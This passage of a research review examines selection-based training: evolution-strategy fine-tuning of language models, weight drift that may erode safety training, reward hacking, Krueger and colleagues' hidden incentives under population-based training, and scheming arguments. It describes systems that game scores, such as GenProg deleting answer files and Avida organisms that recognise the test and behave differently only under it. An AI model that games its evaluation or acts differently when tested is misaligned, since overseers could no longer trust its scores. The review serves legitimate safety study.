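Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues went further in 2023 with a guess-and-check method, which draws new random weights each time until a network classifies every training example correctly. On small problems, such networks classified new examples about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. This suggests that most networks that fit the training data also generalize, whatever method finds them. Guess-and-check is feasible only for tiny training sets. If a random network labels each example as if by a coin flip, fitting 30 examples takes about a billion attempts.

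Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein narrowed the conclusion in a 2024 reply. They also compared random and gradient-trained networks that fitted small training sets perfectly. Making the networks wider improved generalization under gradient descent but not under random guessing, so gradient descent itself does contribute to generalization. Making them deeper worsened generalization similarly for both.

Random guessing becomes practical at scale when it starts from a trained model, as in Gan and Isola's thicket experiments. They report that their method achieves almost nothing on an untrained network and struggles on small pretrained ones. Where guessing succeeded, gradient descent had already produced most of the model's abilities. Gan and Isola leave open how far the method can take a model beyond its original abilities.

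### Fine-tuning language models with 30 copies

Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy with 30 copies per round to train seven language models. They report that earlier work used populations of 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. Before 2025, researchers widely assumed that models with billions of weights would need enormous populations. Each model was trained on 200 Countdown problems for 500 rounds, then tested on 2,000 others. The copies always output their most likely next word, so differences in score came from the weights and not from random word choice.

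The most striking result in the 2025 version of the paper was 60.5% on Qwen-2.5-3B, compared with 32.5% for the best run of GRPO, the gradient-based method. A February 2026 revision added stronger baselines, run with the production-quality library VERL instead of the simpler GRPO-Zero. The VERL column below gives the better of the results from GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops some of GRPO's normalization.

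| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO-Zero (%) | VERL (%) | ES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 54.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

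The evolution strategy is still ahead on every model, but its lead fell from 28 points to 17 on Qwen-2.5-3B and is only two points on Llama-3.2-1B. On the smallest Qwen model, changing the reinforcement learning software raised accuracy from 0.5% to 13.5%. All methods evaluated the same number of answers. The evolution strategy used the same settings throughout, while Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of settings for each GRPO-Zero run and ran VERL with its standard settings.

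Abdi and colleagues found that GRPO did better than evolution strategies in both Countdown comparisons they repeated. On Llama-3.2-1B, their GRPO run reached 37.6% and their evolution strategy 15.2%, close to the 16.8% Qiu and colleagues reported for theirs. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO reached 56.4% and the evolution strategy 53.0%. These are peak validation scores, which tend to be higher than test scores after a fixed number of rounds, but that applies to both methods and can't explain the reversal. Abdi and colleagues suggest that it may come from differences in GRPO software, settings or evaluation. GRPO results on the same small model vary so widely that it is hard to claim evolution strategies are inherently better at this task.

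*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* reports similar accuracy for an evolution strategy and GRPO. On Countdown, a model with four billion weights reached 74.5% under GRPO, 75.1% after 100 rounds of the evolution strategy, and 78.6% after 300. On chemistry questions, the evolution strategy scored 68.1% after 100 rounds and 76.5% after 300, compared with 74.9% for GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues also report mathematics results competitive with those of three published reinforcement learning models. However, they had no separate validation set and used the benchmark scores to choose which of their own checkpoints to present. Some of those scores are therefore probably inflated by the winner's curse.

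It is still unclear why 30 copies suffice. Qiu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning needs changes in only a few effective dimensions. If so, a tiny useful component in each update could be enough, as long as the much larger random component does little harm to task performance.

### Drift and lost abilities

*Matching Accuracy* measured that random component directly. It trained a model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn, with 100 rounds of the evolution strategy per task. At each stage, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO, in a nearly perpendicular direction. GRPO left about 88% of the weights within a hundred-thousandth of their original values, while the evolution strategy left 2% to 4%.

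Nearly all of this movement looks like a random walk. If the scores carried no information at all, the expected distance after $T$ rounds would follow

$$\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, d\, T}{N}$$

With $\alpha = 0.00075$, four billion weights, 30 copies and 100 rounds, the formula gives a distance of 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. After all four tasks, the formula gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that weight changes from their Countdown runs were almost indistinguishable from a random walk. Park and colleagues tested which weight changes had improved their models' ability to assess their own knowledge, and found that a sparse set of large changes accounted for the gain.

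The useful part of an update is therefore small but has a large effect. Moving the original model a short way in GRPO's direction raised task accuracy quickly, and moving it much further reduced accuracy. Moving in the evolution strategy's direction raised accuracy slowly over a far greater distance. On tests unrelated to the training tasks, moving in that direction had much the same effect as moving in a random one. Networks with weights between the two solutions also performed well, so the methods had not found incompatible ways of doing the tasks.

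A random walk is harmless only if it changes weights that don't affect the model's performance. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the score rose 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 under GRPO. With 300 rounds per task instead of 100, the evolution strategy's accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply as training continued.

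The study also measured how much training changed the model's answers, using KL divergence, which is how far two models' probabilities for the same text differ. Training on mathematics changed the answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 under the evolution strategy and 0.01 under GRPO. Across three random seeds, changes on other tasks averaged 53% of the change on the trained task under the evolution strategy and 23% under GRPO. The size of this gap is very uncertain because the seeds varied so much, with a standard deviation of 41 points for the evolution strategy.

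In the Price equation, the drift belongs to the term for changes introduced in copying. Random changes are more likely to damage a well-trained ability than to improve it, so abilities that the score doesn't measure tend to decline even if selection neither favours nor disfavours them. The drift continues because z-scores always have the same spread, so the parent moves just as far when all the copies are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. This could explain why the model of Abdi and colleagues kept getting worse at HellaSwag after its Countdown accuracy had levelled off. Separate tests are needed to show whether refusals and other results of safety training erode in the same way, because a model can lose these while keeping its general knowledge, or the reverse.

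### Much larger populations

The random-walk formula suggests that the drift can be reduced by stopping as soon as the score levels off or by using more copies. Going from 30 copies to 3,000 would shorten the drift tenfold but require 100 times as many evaluations per round.

Sarkar and colleagues developed a method, EGGROLL, that makes large populations affordable. A language model's weights mostly sit in large tables (matrices), and ordinary noise for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns needs $m \times n$ random numbers. EGGROLL builds the noise from two thin matrices, $A$ with $m$ rows and $r$ columns and $B$ with $n$ rows and $r$ columns:

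$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\,A B^{\top}$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r = 1$, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The main calculation uses the parent's weights, so all copies can share it, and each adds only a small correction. Training became over a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights and large populations, and reached up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. The update isn't restricted to such simple patterns, because it averages the noise of many copies.

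*EGGROLL, Unrolled* found that this shortcut loses little. In a simplified model of the score, noise with $r = 1$ adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance of an update at a width of 4,096. The paper also introduced a variant that evaluates one copy per noise vector, whereas EGGROLL evaluates two, adding the noise to one and subtracting it from the other. In 14 fine-tuning experiments on models with up to 14 billion weights, the variant did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 and significantly worse in none, given equal time.

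EGGROLL can also train a language model from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues did this with a small model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. They tried populations from two to 1,048,576 and found that training from scratch required large ones. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a comparison model trained by gradient descent (lower is better). The comparison model had a different architecture, used ordinary decimal arithmetic and was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, so the result shows that the approach works but not that it is better than gradient descent.

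With more copies, the update also comes closer to the true gradient of the averaged score. The method then differs from gradient descent mainly in its use of averaging, which matters for the claim that evolution strategies resist reward hacking.

### The evidence on reward hacking

That claim rests largely on the conciseness experiment of Qiu and colleagues, in which some GRPO runs produced strings of nonsense symbols and no evolution-strategy run did. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B, and the reward compared the length of its answer $y$ with that of the shortest correct answer $s$:

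$$R = -\left|\,\mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{len}(s)\,\right|$$

The training set had two questions. One was the sum 3 + 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. After 1,000 rounds, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each of eight test questions, such as the capital of France. They repeated each setting four times.

The table gives means and standard deviations. A reward of 1 means an answer of exactly the right length, and 0 means the length was off by 2,000 characters. The penalty, where there is one, discourages GRPO from moving away from the original model.

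| Method | Reward | KL divergence from original model | Reward hacking in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | No |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | No |
| ES, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | No |
| ES, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | No |

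The evolution strategy was clearly more consistent between runs, and it stayed closer to the original model for a given reward. But the comparison leaves out every GRPO run that hacked the reward, so the top two rows cover only the runs under those settings that did not hack it. The evolution strategy had also not maximised this reward, which would have given full marks to a single meaningless symbol in reply to 3 + 5. A mean reward of 0.919 corresponds to answers that differ from the ideal length by 162 characters on average, though a few very long answers may account for much of that.

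Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. GRPO samples each word fragment at random, so during training a model may produce a nonsense symbol, receive a high reward and learn to repeat it. In the evolution strategy, each copy gives its most likely answer, so a copy can collect that reward only if its altered weights make the symbol the most likely output. This plausibly explains why rare, odd outputs spread under GRPO. The evolution strategy offers less protection against an exploit that many altered copies already produce as their most likely answer.

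Their other explanation is that an evolution strategy optimizes a whole neighbourhood of weights, and a network that hacks the reward usually doesn't have good neighbours. They note that direct evidence for a related idea, that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward, is still missing. The argument depends on how much noise an exploit can tolerate. If a score is the sum of true value $V$ and error $X$, then averaging over noise gives

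$$J(\theta) = \mathrm{E}\left[V(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right] + \mathrm{E}\left[X(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

The error is still there. Averaging removes only those errors that appear and disappear within the range of the noise.

The two peaks from earlier show both possibilities. Suppose the peak of height 1.0 and width 0.2 is an exploit, and the peak of height 0.9 and width 1 is an honest solution. Their averages are 0.31 and 0.83, so the evolution strategy favours the honest solution even though the exploit scores higher. If the exploit also has a width of 1, its average rises to 0.92 and the evolution strategy favours it. If the honest solution is instead the tall, narrow peak and the exploit is the broad one, averaging turns the honest solution's lead of 0.1 into a deficit of 0.5.

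Strings of nonsense symbols may well be fragile, but flattery, padding and a confident tone probably aren't, because many slightly different networks could show them. Evolved systems have also exploited faulty scores in many simulations (see the section on test exploits). Park and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the conciseness study, changed their own score to close its loophole rather than relying on their evolution strategy to avoid it.

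Qiu and colleagues also suggest that models fine-tuned with evolution strategies are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. The low KL divergence in their experiment supports this for short factual questions. *Matching Accuracy* found a similar advantage after training on Countdown alone, where the model's answers to Countdown problems had changed by 0.21 under the evolution strategy and 0.38 under GRPO. But as training moved on to other tasks, the evolution strategy generally caused larger changes than GRPO did outside the task being trained, where guardrails would usually apply.

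## When selection rewards effects that each training step ignores

In population-based training, the inner and outer loops can favour opposite behaviour even if both use the same measure of performance. A gradient step responds only to the result the network has just produced, while the outer loop may also reward a network for what its earlier actions made possible. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this with two very small tasks and a simulated news site. In both small tasks, ordinary training produced the intended behaviour, and adding an outer loop often produced the opposite.

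### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

Suppose a news site judges its recommendation system by how accurately the system predicts which articles people will click. Accuracy rises if the system learns to predict better, but also if its recommendations drive away the users who are hardest to predict or make users' tastes easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes auto-induced distributional shift. Some of these shifts are welcome. For example, a good collision alarm changes the data it receives because drivers who heed it crash less often.

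An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the network is too small or the training too short.

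Developers often hide incentives from models. For example, they keep test items out of the training data so that a model cannot improve its score by memorizing the answers. Making a learner myopic, so that its training signal covers only the immediate result of each action, should similarly hide any incentive to change its future inputs. The news system may still drive users away by accident, but training does not reward it for doing so. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this approach to rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences fixed, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

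In a realistic system, a hidden incentive is hard to tell from a revealed one that the network failed to pursue. The two small tasks, which Krueger and colleagues call unit tests, are meant to be so easy that a learner will pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### The prediction test

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. It receives no input. The environment has a hidden state $s$, which is 0 or 1 and determines how much the first number varies:

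$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1)$$

Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction on any single step is zero for each. However, if the learner's prediction for the second number, $\hat y_2$, is above 0.5, the state on the next step is 0 and the first number will be exactly zero. The expected total squared error on the current step is

$$s\sigma^2 + \hat y_1^2 + 1 + \hat y_2^2$$

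Raising $\hat y_2$ from zero to just above 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the current step's error and removes $\sigma^2$ from the next step's. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an average error of 2, and one that keeps $\hat y_2$ just above 0.5 has an average error of about 1.25. The bias lowers the average error whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.25.

Gradient descent does not account for this benefit. The current state is already fixed when the learner makes its prediction, so the slope of the error with respect to $\hat y_2$ is $2\hat y_2$, and gradient descent always pushes a positive prediction back towards zero. This can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step removes 0.2% of the bias on average, so a prediction of 0.6 would take about 90 steps to fall to 0.5, and PBT can copy the biased network during that time.

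Krueger and colleagues scored each network on its error in the last step before a comparison, so a network that was already biased one step earlier benefited from a predictable first number. PBT changes only the learning rate of the copies, so the biased predictions must come from different starting values or from noise in training. Learners often kept the bias when trained with PBT and a large population, but almost never did without an outer loop.

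### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here, an agent plays against its own previous action. Its reward on each step is

$$R_t = \mathbf{1}[a_{t-1} = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_t = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

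where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This gives four possible rewards.

| Previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | +½ |
| Defected | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a whole point on the next step. An agent that cooperates on a share $p$ of all steps therefore has a long-run average reward of

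$$\bar R = -\frac{1-p}{2}$$

That is 0 for constant cooperation and −½ for constant defection. An agent passes the test by defecting, because the developer in this scenario wants a learner that responds only to immediate rewards.

The agent observes nothing, not even its own last move. Its policy is a single number that sets its probability $q$ of defecting. The inner loop trains it with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor, the weight on later rewards, to zero, so every update makes defection more likely on average.

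Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Agents without an outer loop passed the test. As they had expected, agents under PBT cooperated more often in larger populations and with shorter intervals between comparisons. Short intervals give the outer loop more influence relative to the inner loop, and a large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative agents whose descendants can spread. The researchers also ran versions in which cooperating left an agent's immediate reward unchanged or increased it. These versions help distinguish agents that tend to cooperate from agents that had not learned to defect.

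The inner loop's push towards defection also weakens once cooperation is established. REINFORCE's average push is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the agent's probability of defecting, so it is about 25 times weaker for an agent that defects 1% of the time than for one that defects half the time. Lowering the learning rate, the only setting PBT could adjust here, weakens the push further.

### How selection overrides a myopic inner loop

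Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the inner loop. If comparisons are ten steps apart, an agent's last reward before a comparison depends partly on its action one step earlier, which falls in the same ten-step interval. An agent that always cooperates then scores 0 and one that always defects scores −½, so PBT copies the cooperator.

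This cannot be the whole explanation, because PBT also produced cooperation when it compared agents after every step, so that the outer loop used the same single reward as the inner loop. The second mechanism is a correlation between an agent's present and past behaviour. An agent that is likely to cooperate now was probably also likely to cooperate one step ago, so its earlier cooperation has probably improved its current environment. PBT rewards the agent for that improvement even though its current action did not cause it.

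In an appendix, Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate until one starts to defect. After each step, PBT replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best but leaves the environments where they are. They work through the first two steps and say that the cycle then repeats. But if there is no inner loop and no new mutation, continuing the calculation shows that defection dies out.

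| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 copies 1 |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, +½ | Cooperate, 0 | 1 copies 2 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 1 copies 3 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 1 copies 3 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 2 copies 3 |
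| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 copies 3 (no change) |

A defector wins only on its first step, while it still benefits from earlier cooperation. The same rules make it hard for cooperation to start among agents that already defect. A lone cooperator scores −1 on its first step, and with an interval of one step, PBT would overwrite it before its cooperation benefited it. With an interval of two, it would score 0 at the comparison and win. The starting mixture of agents therefore matters most when the interval is shortest.

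Krueger and colleagues tested each mechanism with a different algorithm. To isolate the effect of the longer period, they replaced PBT as the outer loop with a second REINFORCE learner that maximized the sum of the last $T$ rewards. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than one. Outer loops that don't copy winners can therefore also cause the effect if they are strong enough.

### Q-learning without an outer loop

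To isolate the correlation, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action. With a discount factor of zero, the estimate is the average of the immediate rewards that the action has earned. The agent acts at random 10% of the time and otherwise chooses the action with the higher estimate.

If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defection would earn 0 on average and cooperation −½, so the agent would learn to defect. But the agent mostly repeats the action with the higher estimated value, so it usually cooperates after cooperating (reward 0) and defects after defecting (reward −½). When a mainly cooperative agent defects at random, it earns +½ and its estimate for defection rises. If that estimate exceeds the one for cooperation, the agent starts to defect repeatedly, earns −½ each time,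 and soon returns to cooperating.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated, and its estimates for cooperation and defection both stayed near −0.07. By the formula for long-run reward, an average of −0.07 means the agent cooperated on 86% of steps, which fits the 80–90% that Krueger and colleagues observed in individual runs. In the other 20 runs, the agent learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.45 for defection and −0.92 for cooperation.

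To produce these failures, Krueger and colleagues gave each agent one artificial memory of defecting and receiving −½, and set its previous action to cooperation. Without these changes, every agent learned to defect. Cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, though there is no proof that it would last forever. Cooperation also depends on the agent not knowing its last action. If the agent kept separate averages for steps after cooperation and steps after defection, defection would average half a point more than cooperation in both cases.

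Similar differences between algorithms appear elsewhere in reinforcement learning. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) extends earlier work in which Q-learning ignored interruptions while Sarsa, a close relative, adapted to them. So a discount factor of zero, or any other single setting, is weak evidence that a learner is myopic.

### A simulated news site

The third experiment has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. On each step, one user visits, a small neural network chooses the article to put at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. Each user type has a loyalty value, which determines how often users of that type visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. Showing an article increases the visiting user type's interest in that type of article. It also changes the user type's loyalty by 0.03 times that interest.

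Small effects can build up quickly under these rules. If a type of user has an interest of 0.5 in the articles it sees, its loyalty rises by 0.015 per visit. After 100 visits, that type is about 4.5 times as likely to appear as one that started out equally common and whose loyalty has not changed.

Krueger and colleagues trained 20 networks at a time to predict clicks, each on its own copy of the site. PBT compared the networks' accuracy every ten steps and copied weights without altering any hyperparameters. The team ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using the same random seeds. PBT improved accuracy and sped up learning. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and made the interests change more overall. A single type of user typically dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

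More accurate networks might change their users more just because they learn faster, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at equal accuracy. PBT was associated with more change in both audience and interests above 60% accuracy, and with less change below it. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong networks can exploit the incentive. However, matching on accuracy cannot fully isolate the incentive's effect, because a narrower audience is easier to predict.

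The pattern held under other settings as long as all user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than its interests. Krueger and colleagues describe the simulation as extremely crude and emphasize that they built the shifts into it. It supports the claim that an outer loop can increase such shifts but doesn't estimate how much this happens on a real site. They also argue that failing the unit tests suggests an algorithm will reveal the same kind of incentive elsewhere. So far, the evidence for this is that PBT failed those tests and then increased the shifts in one larger simulation by the same researchers.

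### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy, context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies, learner $i$ works at step $t$ in copy

$$j = (i + t) \bmod N$$

If $N$ is larger than the interval between comparisons, no learner returns to the same copy before the next comparison. Each learner inherits the results of another learner's actions, and its own investment benefits whichever learner comes next.

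In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose one of five learners defects steadily and the rest cooperate. If the learners don't swap environments, the defector scores −½ and PBT removes it. If they do, the defector takes over a cooperator's environment and scores +½. The learner that takes over the defector's environment scores −1 and PBT replaces it with a copy of the defector, so selection now favours defection, as the inner loop does.

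Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, and in the Q-learning experiment no agent cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten agents with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This may be because the rotation always places learner $i$ directly after learner $i+1$, though Krueger and colleagues did not test this. In a small population with frequent copying, these learners are often near-identical copies, so a cooperator would still tend to follow another cooperator. A random rotation would change which learners follow each other, but the population as a whole would be just as closely related.

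On the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shifts under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the site had developed different audiences, so a network suited to one copy was less suited to the next. A company with a single live audience would also struggle to provide the separate copies the method requires.

The more common safeguard is to train offline, on data recorded in advance, so that a model's outputs cannot affect its later inputs. Krueger and colleagues think this safeguard may be brittle, because a developer who doesn't know which part of the procedure hides an incentive may remove that part by accident.

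### Developers as an outer loop

Developers also train models, compare the results and adjust their methods, so ordinary development has some of the structure of an outer loop. The selection pressure is usually much weaker than under PBT, because a developer chooses once among finished runs, while PBT can replace weak networks hundreds of times within a run. Krueger and colleagues point out that PBT selects weights directly, while most other tuning methods influence them only through the hyperparameters. If a developer starts each run from new random weights, a habit stored in the old weights disappears unless the chosen settings tend to produce it again.

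The score must also reflect the delayed effects. In Xu and colleagues' logic puzzles, a model's answer to one puzzle could not make the next one easier, so this incentive was absent. It could be present in a user trial that measures how often people come back over several months. Even then, selection favours a model for changing its users only if the model itself benefits. If two recommendation systems serve the same people in turn, each gains from changes the other has caused, much as under context swapping, whereas systems with separate groups of users keep the results of their own influence. It is still unclear how much ordinary tuning favours such influence in practice.

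### A fault in the objective or in the learned model

AI safety researchers often distinguish between training that rewards the wrong behaviour (outer misalignment) and training that rewards the right behaviour but produces a model with some other aim (inner misalignment). Cooperation under PBT is closer to outer misalignment. The inner loop rewarded defection, but the full procedure also included a selection rule that rewarded cooperation, and agents spread by doing well under that rule. Krueger and colleagues call performance metrics "incomplete specifications" because the choice of learning algorithm also influences how a model achieves a good result.

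Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two meanings of "episode", the stretch of activity that training treats as a unit. The intuitive episode is the unit a developer has in mind, such as one conversation or one game. The incentivized episode is the period whose results training directly pressures the model to optimize. In the prisoner's dilemma, the intuitive episode is a single step, but the outer loop favours behaviour that increases reward on the next one. Carlsmith cites the Q-learning and PBT results as a reason to examine the details of a training process before assuming that the two periods match.

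Language models provide a milder example without any outer loop. Training scores a model's prediction of each word fragment separately. However, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that later predictions use the model's internal results from earlier positions, so gradient descent also adjusts the earlier calculations to help with later predictions. The incentivized episode is therefore the whole passage. Ordinary pretraining still gives the model no incentive to change the text, because the text is already fixed.

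A model might also develop aims that reach beyond the incentivized episode. One argument for this is that such aims can be simpler: "collect stamps" is a shorter description than "collect stamps until midnight", and if both produce the same behaviour in training, the data do not rule out the simpler one. The main counterargument is that gradient descent pushes against giving up immediate reward for a later benefit. This has little force if the long-term aim does not reduce reward during training. The unit tests cannot settle the dispute because their agents consist of one or two adjustable numbers, which can encode a habit of cooperating but not a plan or a goal.

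The prisoner's dilemma test is difficult to apply to a language model. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a post by one of the test's designers, explains that the test evaluates learning algorithms, whereas a pretrained language model has already finished learning and somehow has to be told its goal. If the model then cooperates, it may only be imitating the cooperative people in its training data. A comment on the post suggests using material far from that data, such as an invented language, to make simple imitation a less likely explanation.

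## Behaviour that exploits or recognises the test

A candidate can also score well by exploiting or recognising the test. It may exploit an error in the evaluator, such as a simulation that miscalculates a force. It may behave differently under test, so that its score is accurate for the test but not for ordinary use. Or it may satisfy the judge without doing the task, because there is an easier way to meet the criterion. Developers can remove an evaluator error by correcting the software, but they need to rewrite a criterion that is too easy to satisfy. To catch behaviour that changes under test, they have to measure a model under ordinary conditions, or in tests that it can't tell apart from them.

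Behaviour that exploits or recognises the test is a deceptive trait if it raises the score while lowering the model's true value. The term doesn't imply intention, and selection doesn't require it. Suppose one random alteration in 10,000 makes a network trigger a fault that gives it full marks. A genetic algorithm that tests 1,000 networks per round for 100 rounds will produce about ten such networks, even if none of them leaves descendants. If selection uses tournaments of two, the descendants of just one could fill the population in about 13 rounds, unless chance removes them early. The networks need no internal representation of the test or the fault.

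Candidates that satisfy a judge without doing the task can arise in the same way, and often sooner, because a shortcut tends to be simpler than the intended solution. Test-dependent behaviour also requires a cue, a feature present in the test but not in ordinary use. If a behaviour is an advantage elsewhere but gets a candidate eliminated when it is detected in the test, selection favours candidates that avoid it only when the cue is present.

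### Exploits in evolved networks, programs and bodies

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary experiments with surprising results. In one, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. A network scored well by eating the food and leaving the poison. The researchers changed which objects were edible in each generation so that networks couldn't inherit the answers.

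Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The program had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could succeed by reversing its response to the last result. The researchers discovered the alternation when they examined these strangely simple networks. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem, because alternating is then right only about half the time.

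A team at the University of Freiburg trained a network to play the Atari game Q\*bert, using the points it earned as the score. The network learned to complete the first level in a way that triggered an unknown bug. The game didn't advance to the next level, and the network kept collecting points while the platforms blinked. The record rose from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The exploit is obvious in a recording of the game, but the developers of another version of Q\*bert had not known about the bug. The team used an evolution strategy, so selection-based methods don't always avoid reward hacking.

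GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, but researchers inspected the programs and found them still broken. One candidate had deleted the files containing the correct answers, which made the scoring program give every candidate full marks. Because all the scores were then the same, this one random variant disabled selection without gaining an advantage over its rivals or needing selection to spread it.

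Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures improved on earlier jumps almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw heavy blocks on top of a long pole. The creatures toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole into the air without jumping.

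The food-and-poison and Q\*bert experiments evolved neural networks. So did a tic-tac-toe project, whose player won by choosing squares so far away that its opponents ran out of memory. GenProg evolved programs, as did a project on brakes for landing aircraft, in which enormous forces overflowed the calculation and counted as zero. Krcah's creatures, like the earlier ones by Karl Sims that inspired them, had evolved bodies as well as evolved controllers. (A later section covers robots that evolved misleading signals.)

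These anecdotes show that such exploits occur, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose the best from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing went wrong. The collection also leaves out exploits that nobody noticed. Researchers caught most of the reported ones because a score was implausibly high or a solution looked absurd, so an exploit worth only a few extra points could easily have escaped attention. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, but such a survey would also miss the exploits that nobody noticed.

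### Avida: slow in the test, fast outside it

The clearest example of test-dependent behaviour comes from Avida, a system in which short computer programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves and compete for limited resources. Organisms that also perform computational tasks can run their code faster and therefore replicate faster.

Charles Ofria was studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. He wanted to separate their tolerance of harmful mutations from the benefits of performing tasks, so he tried to prevent any mutation from increasing the replication rate. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant in an isolated test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and kept the others.

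Ofria tested mutants in a separate environment and removed only those that replicated faster than their parents. Replication rates were constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they recognised them. They therefore passed the test and replicated quickly once back in the main population.

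Two mutations could be enough to produce this result. The first would make an organism stop replicating when it receives the test inputs. This mutant would pass the test and lose little in the main population if those inputs are rare there. The second would make its descendants replicate faster, but the test wouldn't detect the improvement because they also stop replicating during it. Since the test removes every mutant whose faster replication it detects, the only improvements left in the population are those it misses.

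Ofria first responded by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. The organisms had evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the main environment.

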